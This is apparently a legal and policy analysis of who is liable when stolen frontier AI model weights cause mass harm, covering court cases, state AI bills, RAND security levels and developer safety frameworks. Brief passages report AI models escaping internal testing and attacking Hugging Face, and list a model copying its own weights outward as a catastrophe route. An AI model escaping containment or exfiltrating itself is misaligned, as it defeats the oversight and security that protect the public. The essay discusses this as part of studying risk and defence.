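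A federal court in California later found the chain of events between a theft and a death too long for liability. In June 2015, a federal ranger parked his family's car on the San Francisco waterfront, leaving a loaded, government-issued pistol in a backpack inside. When the family returned from a restaurant less than an hour and a half later, the windows were smashed and the backpack was gone. Four days later and half a mile away, a man found the pistol wrapped in a cloth near a bench on a pier. He fired it, and the bullet ricocheted off the ground and killed Kathryn Steinle.

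Her parents sued the government for the ranger's carelessness and lost. In *James Steinle v. United States* (2021), the Ninth Circuit applied California law and considered the death too remote from the way the ranger had stored the gun. It noted that someone had broken into the car, taken an ordinary-looking backpack, found the pistol in it, and wrapped and abandoned the pistol. A second man then fired it, apparently aimlessly, and the bullet ricocheted. The court did not decide whether the ranger had owed Steinle a duty, and it accepted that a later crime does not always rule out liability.

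In *Steinle*, the person who took the backpack probably did not know there was a gun in it, while someone who steals a frontier model's weights knows what they are. A terrorist attack is also deliberate rather than accidental, and it is exactly what security for a dangerous model is supposed to prevent. The case of Ramakrishnan's insider, who steals the model and kills people with it himself, is therefore much easier for the victims than *Steinle*.

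The hypothetical attack that killed 60 people is closer to *Steinle*. Two years passed between the theft and the deaths, and the attackers may have got their copy from people who got it from the thieves. The developer would stress each of those steps. The families would reply that stolen files are easy to copy and pass on, so the developer should have expected them to pass through a chain of unknown holders.

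*Steinle* does not contradict the Florida anthrax decision, which concerned duty and left this kind of question open. But the outcome could depend on where the victims sue. According to the RAND findings, most American courts hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to cause reasonably foreseeable harm. In practice, some require the harm to have been especially foreseeable, and others impose no liability even then. A cyberattack with victims in 20 states could produce suits under several sets of rules.

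### Damages: more harm than a company can pay for

Negligence law mainly compensates people for injury, death and property damage, and for the financial losses that result. Choi notes that courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, such as lost profits. If attackers used a stolen model to help shut down a payment network, thousands of shops might lose money and have no claim, although a person injured in the same attack could sue.

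Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes find ways to restrict "enormous" liability, and that a company cannot pay more than it has. These limits weaken the incentive to spend money on security under both rules, but they can weaken it more under strict liability. Suppose that the catastrophe in the earlier example would do $40 billion of harm, but the developer could pay only $15 billion. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $150 million a year in damages without the extra security, or $175 million with it ($75 million in damages and $100 million for the security). It would therefore leave the security out, even though the public would be better off with it.

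Under negligence, the extra security would free the developer from liability altogether, so the developer would spend $100 million on it to avoid $150 million in expected damages. Ramakrishnan counts this as an advantage of negligence when a company might go bankrupt. But the advantage depends on how courts treat factual cause. If victims had to prove that the extra security would have stopped the particular theft, they would succeed only about half the time. The developer would then expect to pay $75 million without it, and would again choose not to buy the security.

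If the developer could pay only $5 billion, neither rule would give it enough reason to spend the $100 million. Partly for this reason, van der Merwe and colleagues think liability should supplement safety regulation rather than replace it. A regulator could require the extra security before any theft, regardless of how much the company could pay afterwards.

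## The case that the thief, not the developer, is responsible

Under negligence, a developer that guarded its weights badly may owe damages for killings that other people planned and carried out. People who would almost never hold the developer liable think this puts the blame in the wrong place. After the developer's lapse, somebody stole the weights, and somebody, perhaps a different person, decided to kill with them. Both chose to do something they knew was wrong. The developer may only have forgotten to cancel a former contractor's password, and paying damages for 60 deaths is a very heavy penalty for that.

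The developer is also a victim, since it spent heavily on a model that a rival or a gang now has for free. If the thief was a foreign intelligence service, supporters can add that defending companies against other governments is the state's job, and that nobody expects a shipping line to fight off a navy. Making the developer pay could also help a hostile government, which could steal an American company's model, cause a disaster with it and leave the company to face the lawsuits.

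### When a hack counts as a superseding cause

In court, this argument usually takes the form of superseding cause, the defence that a later act ended the first party's liability. Lawsuits against hacked companies suggest how it might work for stolen weights. Sonic, an American fast-food chain, used the defence after hackers stole customers' data. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, the test a federal judge in Ohio applied in 2021 required Sonic to show that the hackers' crimes were independent of its own careless security, that they were enough by themselves to cause the hack, and that the hack was not reasonably foreseeable. The judge found that the facts on all three points were in dispute and refused to rule for Sonic without a trial.

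An AI developer would struggle to meet this test if the thief logged in with the contractor's old password, because the theft then depended on the developer's lapse. A spy who used a software flaw that nobody knew about would be a better example of an independent cause. Even then, a large developer that had published its SB 53 security plans could hardly call the theft unforeseeable.

The developer would also point to the attackers' own decision to kill. But that decision was not enough to cause the deaths if the attackers could not have built the weapon without the model. And the developer could not call the attack unforeseeable if its own tests had shown that the model could help build such a weapon.

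The defence therefore helps in fewer cases than its supporters might hope. A developer with excellent security was not negligent, so it doesn't need the defence unless it faces strict liability. If the developer left the weights open to thieves, theft is the danger that security exists to prevent, and the Restatement rule on foreseeable crimes counts against the defence. The defence is most useful to a developer that was careless but could not have expected what followed. A jury might reasonably excuse the developer if, for example, a contractor copied a model that had shown no dangerous abilities in any test, and four years later someone combined it with a newly invented technique to design a toxin.

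Judges have recently let several negligence claims over hacks go ahead. MLex's *US judge lets negligence, contract claims advance in MOVEit data breach case* (2025) reports one against Progress Software, the maker of the hacked MOVEit program. Mealey's *Only Negligence Claim Survives Dismissal In Casino Ransomware Attack Case* (2026) reports another against the owners of a Philadelphia casino. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss a suit in which Celsius, a failed cryptocurrency lender, accused the internet company Cloudflare of poor security around access keys. None of these rulings established that the company was liable.

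Some hacked companies have won early on grounds other than the thief's responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *SimonMed Imaging Snags Win in Suit Over February Data Breach* (2025) reports that SimonMed, a medical imaging company, defeated a suit because the plaintiffs had not shown that it owed them a duty of care, though the judge let them amend their claim. Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026) describes a plaintiff who lost partly because she had not shown that the stolen data was the kind a fraudster would need to open a cellphone account. A stranger killed with a stolen model has even less connection to the developer than people have to a company that holds their data. The developer may therefore do better to deny that it owed a duty than to blame the thief, except in states with a precedent like Florida's anthrax decision.

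### What Linwei Ding's conviction shows about Google

Criminal cases support the claim that the developer is a victim. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the files as covering Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but does not mention model weights.

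In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official said Ding had betrayed "both the U.S. and his employer", and another described Google as a partner in protecting American technology. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, and that prosecutors did not charge Google, which said it had cooperated with them. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

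The US government also acted against those who might have profited from the theft. In October it imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in startups. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) quotes a State Department spokesman on the harm such thefts do to "American jobs, businesses, and investments".

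Google might still be liable to someone injured with its stolen files, even though it was the victim of the theft. No such person appeared in Ding's case, so no court had to consider the question. The explosives companies in Anchorage were victims of burglary, and they still had to pay for the damage to their neighbours' property.

Federal law also treats information as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that left its weights on an unprotected server could therefore have trouble proving that anyone had stolen a trade secret, though the intruder might have broken other laws. To get trade-secret protection, a company has to show much the same care that would defeat a negligence suit.

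Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If Ding had taken weights and someone had used them to kill people, the families' lawyers would surely have asked how he could keep copying files for almost a year if the theft was so feeble.

### State attackers and SB 1047

The complaint that no company can stop a foreign state came up in 2024 over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers, before training a covered model, to adopt security appropriate to the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded group, often working for a government, that breaks into a network and stays there.

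One critic considered this the bill's biggest flaw, because a patient attacker can always find a weakness in either the software or the staff. The bill's requirement for outside audits could make theft easier, since spies could break into the auditing firm first, and few employees would hesitate to open an attachment from their company's auditor. The developer would then face penalties, while the company that sold it the failed security software could use its licence terms to avoid liability.

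Auditors do add risk, since everyone with access to a developer's systems gives a thief another way in. But the bill required only appropriate protections, so a developer that had them and still lost its weights to a spy agency would not have broken this rule.

The critic's worry is more convincing as a point about hindsight. After almost any break-in, investigators can find something the company should have done differently, and "appropriate" security could gradually come to mean security that prevented the theft. A legislature could reduce this danger by setting a definite security standard in advance. A developer could then show that it met the standard on the day of the theft.

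Exempting developers from liability for every theft by a foreign state would be much cruder than relying on negligence law, which already protects a developer that took reasonable care but could not stop a stronger attacker. The exemption would also protect a developer that left its weights on an open server, if a foreign spy was the one who took them. And every hacked developer would have a reason to blame a foreign government, even without good evidence.

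### The Illinois bill

Illinois considered a far wider exemption in 2026. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause "intentionally or recklessly". To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

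The exemption does not exclude theft, and on a plain reading it would have covered most careless storage. The bill does not define recklessness, but the word usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. A developer that forgot to cancel a contractor's password was careless but probably not reckless. If its managers had read repeated warnings that any employee could copy the weights, and had ignored them to save money, a court could well call that reckless.

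The timing of the theft would also have mattered. The protocol had to summarise how the developer secured unreleased weights, so a company that broke its own security rules before release could lose the exemption. After release, the exemption no longer depended on following the protocol. A company could then fail to password-protect the weights, in breach of its own published rules, and still owe nothing. The bill also set no minimum level of security, so a company could reduce its risk of losing the exemption by promising very little.

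The bill fits a model stolen before release poorly, because the developer would not yet have published the required transparency report. The developer might argue that publishing one later was enough, or rely on an exception for a model it did not expect to differ materially, in abilities or risks, from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by signing a testing agreement with a US federal agency, either of which might solve the problem of the missing report.

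The threshold has the odd result that families could still sue a careless developer for negligence if its stolen model helped someone kill 60 people with nerve gas, but would probably get nothing if the gas killed 100. A supporter could reply that the largest disasters are the ones that would bankrupt a useful company. The Vienna Convention addresses the same worry with a cap on liability and compulsory insurance, whereas SB 3444 mainly required developers to produce documents.

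OpenAI backed the bill, and a spokesperson told Wired that its approach would reduce serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed it as "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Weil said developers would get "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent and recklessness are not the usual standard for companies doing highly dangerous things, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved.

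In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". In testimony quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), she said that OpenAI had supported the bill because it might help align state and national rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence on liability for an endorsement. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill, because publishing a protocol and a report is only a condition for the liability exemption, and without the exemption there would be little left to support.

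The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the bill's official record, shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May without a vote. Lawmakers instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says SB 315's main new feature is an annual audit by an outside firm, the kind of requirement that the critic of SB 1047 thought spies would exploit. SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue, and CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports an amendment to clarify that it creates no civil liability. SB 3444 would have gone much further by abolishing liability for the worst disasters.

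### New York's clause on other people's crimes

The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025, according to AGORA's copy, limited when harm by "an intervening human actor", such as a terrorist with a stolen model, could be attributed to a developer. The harm counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

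The last condition would have excused a developer that lost its weights to a spy despite reasonable security, so the clause comes close to a negligence standard. The word "probable" could also have excused many careless developers. In the earlier made-up forecast, the deadly attack is foreseeable but has only a one in a thousand chance. A court that took "probable" to mean "more likely than not" would almost never count such an attack as probable. But judges often use the word more loosely, for something that might well follow from an act.

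The clause affected only which disasters met the act's definition of critical harm. It did not determine who had to compensate the victims, and the developer might still have had to report the theft.

New York then dropped the clause. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with one whose test, like SB 53's, is whether the developer's activity would "materially contribute" to the harm. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Harm is no longer excluded from the definition just because the developer could not reasonably have prevented the crime.

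Under one provision that survived in a similar form, nothing in the act prevents a large developer from asserting that another person or factor may be responsible for the harm. This lets the developer blame the thief, but the provision gives courts no reason to accept the argument. The act also leaves victims' existing rights unchanged, so a superseding-cause defence would still have to succeed under ordinary tort law.

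### Who pays if only the thief is liable

The practical objection to blaming only the thief is that the thief will seldom pay, as Arnold argued in the case for strict liability. Sanctions can keep American money from a company that benefits from a theft, but they do not compensate anyone injured by use of the stolen model.

A developer that owed the victims nothing would also have too little reason to spend money on security, because it would count only its own losses. In the earlier example, spending $100 million a year to halve a 1 percent chance of theft was worthwhile if the catastrophe would do $40 billion of harm. If the theft would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business, the security would save it only $25 million a year on average, so it would not spend the $100 million.

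Even $5 billion may be too high for the thefts the public has most reason to fear. A terrorist group that steals a model probably won't take the developer's customers, as a competitor might, and the developer can keep selling access because it still has the original files. Damage to its reputation would give the developer another reason to be careful, but SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with a $100 million security bill.

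Supporters could answer that regulators should set security standards and the government should compensate victims. That would deal with both problems and be fairer to a developer that had done everything asked of it. But SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mostly require large developers to write and follow their own security plans, and neither sets up a compensation fund.

Courts can hold both the thief and the developer responsible. American courts often divide responsibility among several wrongdoers, under rules that differ from state to state. Suppose a jury awards the families $600 million and assigns 90 percent of the blame to the thieves and the attackers and 10 percent to the developer. In a state where each wrongdoer pays only its own share, the developer would owe $60 million. In a state where each is liable for the whole sum, the developer would owe all $600 million and could try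 to recover $540 million from the criminals. The first rule reflects the criminals' greater guilt, but the families would not receive the other $540 million unless someone found the criminals and they had the money to pay.

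## How likely theft is, and whether developers can prevent it

Strict liability and negligence give different results mainly when a thief gets past reasonable security. The choice between them therefore matters more if foreign intelligence services can defeat any security a company can buy.

### The record so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights from a leading developer as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. The report mentions other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems. The biggest accusation of 2026, covered in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), concerned distillation, not stolen weights.

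A smaller company probably did lose its weights to a thief. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells AI writing and image tools, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories. Files that appeared to include the weights of its image generator soon spread online. This may contradict the finding of no confirmed theft, depending on how much evidence counts as confirmation. Weights can also be leaked by people the developer gave them to. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

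Two leading developers had security incidents in autumn 2026, but neither is known to have lost any model weights. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' details, but said the intrusion did not reach model weights. In the same month, TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

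An earlier incident at Anthropic may be better evidence of the company's ability to notice a theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was running without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The contractors' route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available for about two of them. Anthropic closed the route on the day it found out, but only learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. Nobody took any weights, but people with modest access got to use a powerful model with a safeguard missing, which is much of what a thief would want.

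Models themselves have also broken into other companies' systems. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped internal testing in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

### How much a clean record proves

A short record without thefts is weak evidence that thefts are very rare. Suppose six developers have each guarded valuable weights for three years, which makes 18 developer-years. If each developer had a 2 percent annual chance of theft, the chance of no thefts would be 0.98^18, or about 70 percent. With a 10 percent annual chance, it would be about 15 percent. The record would be evidence against a rate as high as 10 percent, but it could hardly distinguish 1 percent from 3 percent.

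This also assumes that the public would hear about every theft. If it heard about only half of them, a true rate of 10 percent would still leave about a 40 percent chance that no theft was publicly known. There are good reasons to think thefts would stay secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A spy who has copied a model gains nothing by announcing it, and the developer may not know about the theft. If it does know, neither California nor New York will require it to report the theft unless someone dies or is injured.

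RAND's report also gives reasons to think that a determined state would succeed. American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security. But the weights of leading models take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice than copying a password or a design document. Even if each attempt has only a 1 percent chance of success, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed.

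### Five levels of security

RAND's report proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. It bases them partly on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. For each level, it lists the measures that would probably be needed at a minimum, as a guide for security teams rather than a standard that a company can pass or fail.

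| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random | Encryption, multifactor login, records of access |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of security |
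| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no network connection to the outside world; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

A system at one of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers it is meant to stop. The wording is more cautious for SL5, the highest level, where one could "plausibly" claim that the system would. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it. Because a thief needs only one way in, a company cannot make up for careless hiring with better encryption.

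A developer at SL2 could keep out most professional hackers and still lose its model to a disgruntled employee. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. Linwei Ding, for example, copied confidential files for almost a year while working as an engineer at Google, though the case against him did not involve model weights.

AI companies make money by running models for customers over the internet, which conflicts with SL5. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could protect an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. It recommended storing the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. For those copies, it wanted developers to build hardware that would let the model answer questions without releasing the weights. It also wanted to prevent even trusted staff from carrying large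 amounts of data out of the room. In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the two highest. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said no model was safe unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

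Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the only outgoing connection carries 1 megabyte a second, copying it takes about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Some experts considered this an excellent defence with little disruption to ordinary users. Others thought it would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

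Opposing experts in a negligence trial would disagree in the same ways. Their disagreements would matter less if the developer had failed to meet SL2, since few experts would defend security below that level for a dangerous model.

### Where developers stand

Since 2024, progress on the highest security level has mostly been planning. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first draft from May, focuses on measures that developers must plan years in advance, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. Its drafters worked with leading AI companies and government partners, and they left many other necessary measures to later revisions. In July, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described protecting weights against top-tier attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

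A court could hardly find a company negligent for lacking security that nobody can buy. It might still ask whether a reasonable company would have trained a model that needed such security, or kept it on a server connected to the internet. If courts refuse to consider this, negligence law will never cover thefts by the most capable states, and only strict liability or a regulator could give developers a reason to wait until adequate security exists.

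Practice at the lower levels is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly the SL3 group, while others have made no public security commitment. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, which SL2 rules out. The speaker named no company and expected the practice to decline, so the remark is only modest evidence.

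Anthropic has published more detail about its security than most developers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) announced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 under a standard the company calls ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) lists the security measures it had planned for this standard, including requiring more than one person to approve access to weights, making that access expire, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. Several of these match RAND's list for SL3. The published plan does not show that the measures work, and outsiders cannot easily check.

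### What Anthropic promises about theft

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

Anthropic will keep ASL-3 protections or better for any model that reaches the lowest weapons threshold, which means it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. It recommends that every developer of such a model be able to argue convincingly that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams much more dangerous.

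A higher threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new weapon capable of killing on the scale of COVID-19. For these models, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4. In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, but does not promise SL4.

For models that could automate AI research, the recommendation also covers theft by attackers backed by "top-tier states" and by insiders with the most access, including the chief executive. Anthropic again suggests security of about SL4, which seems too low. RAND defines SL4 as enough to stop most of a leading state's standard operations but not its highest-priority ones, and a state would surely prioritize stealing such a model. Anthropic's plan includes ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, but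 these projects do not yet protect any models.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy judged ASL-3 by whether it gave strong protection against what Anthropic called "non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The current policy still uses the term ASL-3 for protections in place, and its changelog records no reversal of the exclusion.

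Anthropic's first reason was that the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. Its second was that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. These are reasonable points about the total risk, but they would not help much in a lawsuit after an insider had stolen the model. The victims' lawyers would point out that the company had foreseen this kind of theft and decided that its standard need not cover it. The company would answer that it had compared the risks and spent its money where it would do the most good, as reasonable care requires.

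The policy also requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the security of the models it covers, estimate the remaining risk from each threat, and discuss whether Anthropic has crossed its thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standards. Those standards mention theft by name, so a report that ignored stolen copies would be incomplete. Anthropic published the first report, *Risk Report* (2026), in February. A later analysis of what might happen if a model pursued its own goals lists eight routes to catastrophe, one of which is the model copying its weights to outside computers.

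Failing to follow this policy would not in itself violate SB 53, because Anthropic addresses the act's requirements in separate documents, but it could still be evidence of negligence.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI also ties its security to what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, notes that High capability in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in improving AI itself triggers security controls, while some of the other safeguards apply only if OpenAI releases the model. This difference makes sense because a thief can steal a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

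The same analysis found that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability. That gap became more pressing in August 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, sorts its risk tiers into hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Security has its own chapter, so the framework treats theft as something to prevent, not as a category of harm. This can work, since a stolen model would do its damage through one of the four categories, but only if the risk estimate for each category includes use by thieves as well as customers. Capability tests do not provide that estimate, because their results are the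 same whether the chance of theft is 1 percent or 50 percent.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale more directly. It recommended about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. SL2 looks weak for a model that could help build a bioweapon, because by RAND's definitions it is not meant to stop insiders or criminal syndicates.

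Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework was vaguer. It promised to limit access to the most dangerous models and to protect them against hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. A company that names the attackers it expects to stop, as Anthropic does, gives a future plaintiff a more specific promise to cite. The public can also learn more from specific promises, so it would be unfortunate if lawsuits led companies to make vague ones instead.

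### Putting theft into a risk estimate

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer faces a 2 percent chance of theft each year, that a stolen copy has a 5 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe would kill 1,000 people:

0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1 expected death for each year of exposure to theft.

Suppose also that misuse through the developer's own service causes one expected death a year. The total for misuse is then two, and leaving out theft would halve it. This could change what the developer works on first. If it estimated that sabotage by the model itself causes 1.5 expected deaths a year, it would work on misuse before sabotage only if it counted theft.

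Leaving theft out of the estimate becomes a more serious error as the developer's other safeguards improve. If the developer adds filters that stop 90 percent of the misuse through its service, the expected deaths from that source fall from 1 to 0.1. The filters do nothing about a stolen copy, so the total falls only from 2 to 1.1, and theft accounts for about 91 percent of what remains. A developer that had never estimated theft would believe it had cut the risk of misuse by 90 percent, when it had cut it by 45 percent.

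Different figures would support Anthropic's decision to worry more about jailbreaks than theft. If jailbreaks gave thousands of people an unguarded model and caused ten expected deaths a year, while theft caused one, theft would account for only one death in 11. People who aren't thieves can also get a model without its safeguards, as did the contractors who used Mythos Preview without its biology filters.

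The estimate also depends on who the thieves are. A foreign intelligence service may be more likely to succeed than a criminal gang but less likely to use the model for mass murder. The following figures, also invented, give the same total as before:

| Thief | Chance of theft each year | Chance that the copy leads to the catastrophe | Expected deaths per year of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
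| Criminals, terrorists and insiders | 0.5% | 14% | 0.7 |
| Foreign intelligence services | 1.5% | 2% | 0.3 |
| All thieves | 2% | 5% | 1 |

In this example, security that stopped everyone in the first row would prevent only a quarter of the thefts but 70 percent of the expected deaths. SL3 could therefore be well worth paying for, even if no company can reach SL5. The calculation would change if intelligence services tended to lose control of the weights they stole. If their copies had a 10 percent chance of leading to the catastrophe, the second row would rise to 1.5 expected deaths and exceed the first.

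Nobody knows the true figures, but theft would still account for half an expected death a year if the overall chance of theft were 1 percent, and two if it were 4 percent.

### What experts expected the law to achieve

Even a developer that estimates the risk well may spend too little on reducing it, since most of the harm would fall on other people. In the RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked which legal and policy measures would give developers better incentives. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy rated 11 categories of measures over three rounds. The study used the Delphi method, which lets panel members reconsider their answers between rounds in light of one another's views.

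The experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and by the end they had become more doubtful that most of them were feasible. The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what.

Liability is in neither group, so the main findings give little support to the view that lawsuits will make developers careful or to the view that lawsuits are useless. The study was also about preventing catastrophes, and a liability rule that prevented nothing could still be worth having because it compensated victims.

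The findings are more directly relevant to security. The experts would probably have preferred a voluntary standard based on one of RAND's levels to a law requiring developers to meet it. But a low rating can mean that a measure would not work or that no legislature would pass it. The experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and Romanosky and colleagues suggest looking to the states and industry instead. The states have since done more than this pessimism might suggest. California passed SB 53 seven months after the last round, and Illinois later required annual outside audits, one of the measures the experts rated lowest.

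Romanosky and colleagues also recommend legal safe harbours, which would protect researchers from being sued for looking for security weaknesses. This could help expose poor security before a thief finds it.

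## Whether a harm can be traced to a stolen copy, and would have happened anyway

Even under strict liability, the victims' families would have to show that the attackers used a particular company's model. If they did, the company could still argue that the attackers would have killed just as many people with a model that anyone can download.

Unlike a hosted model, a stolen copy leaves the developer no logs, so any records of its use are on the attackers' machine. The attackers can also rename the files, train the model further, merge its weights with another model's, or quantise it, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper chips.

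If the attackers did not change the weights, investigators can check that the files are identical, as Matthew Di Ferrante did with the leaked LLaMA. For altered copies, they need a provenance test. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts these tests by the access they require. Some require only sending the model questions, some require running it and recording its internal activity, and some require only the file.

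### Comparing the weights

The most reliable tests compare two files of weights. A developer begins training by setting the weights to random numbers, and traces of those numbers remain after training. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use these traces in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to test whether two models began from the same random numbers.

Each layer of a model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. An engineer could shuffle them, rearrange the connections to match, and get a model that gives the same answers. Unit 5 in one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 5 in an unrelated model than any other unit in that layer. The test pairs each unit in the first model with the most similar unit in the second, then checks whether the paired units tend to occupy the same positions. If they do, the models almost certainly share an origin.

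Zhu and colleagues tried this on the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same design, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, a descendant of Meta's Llama 2 that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used for Llama 2. That much retraining, which few thieves could afford, did not hide the connection to Llama 2.

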